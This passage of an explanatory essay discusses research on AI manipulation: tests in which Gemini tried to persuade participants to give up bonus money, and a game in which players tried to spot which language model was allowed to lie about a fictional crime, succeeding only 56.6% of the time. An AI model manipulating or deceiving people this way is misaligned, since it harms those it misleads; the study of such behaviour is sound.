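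The legal standard is also hard to test in advance, because researchers can't ethically cause participants significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues instead used small, mostly pretend losses, hoping these would indicate larger risks. A model that can get someone to give up part of a bonus for a supplement may or may not be able to get them to stop taking their medicine.

None of the tests that Akbulut and colleagues describe is a Turing test, and the part of Article 5 they quote doesn't depend on whether anyone thinks the AI is human. In their own finance and health tasks, the researchers told participants that they were trying out an AI service, so the tasks didn't require Gemini to pass for human.

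*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that comes closer to Turing's format. Players questioned two language models, knowing that both were machines, and had to decide which one had permission to lie about a fictional crime. In 415 completed games, they were right 56.6% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. A simple rule based on signs such as shorter and less helpful answers was right 75.6% of the time.

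In this game, the models lied about more than whether they were human, but the players lost nothing by choosing wrongly. No human played the liar, so the game can't show whether the models lied as well as a person would have.
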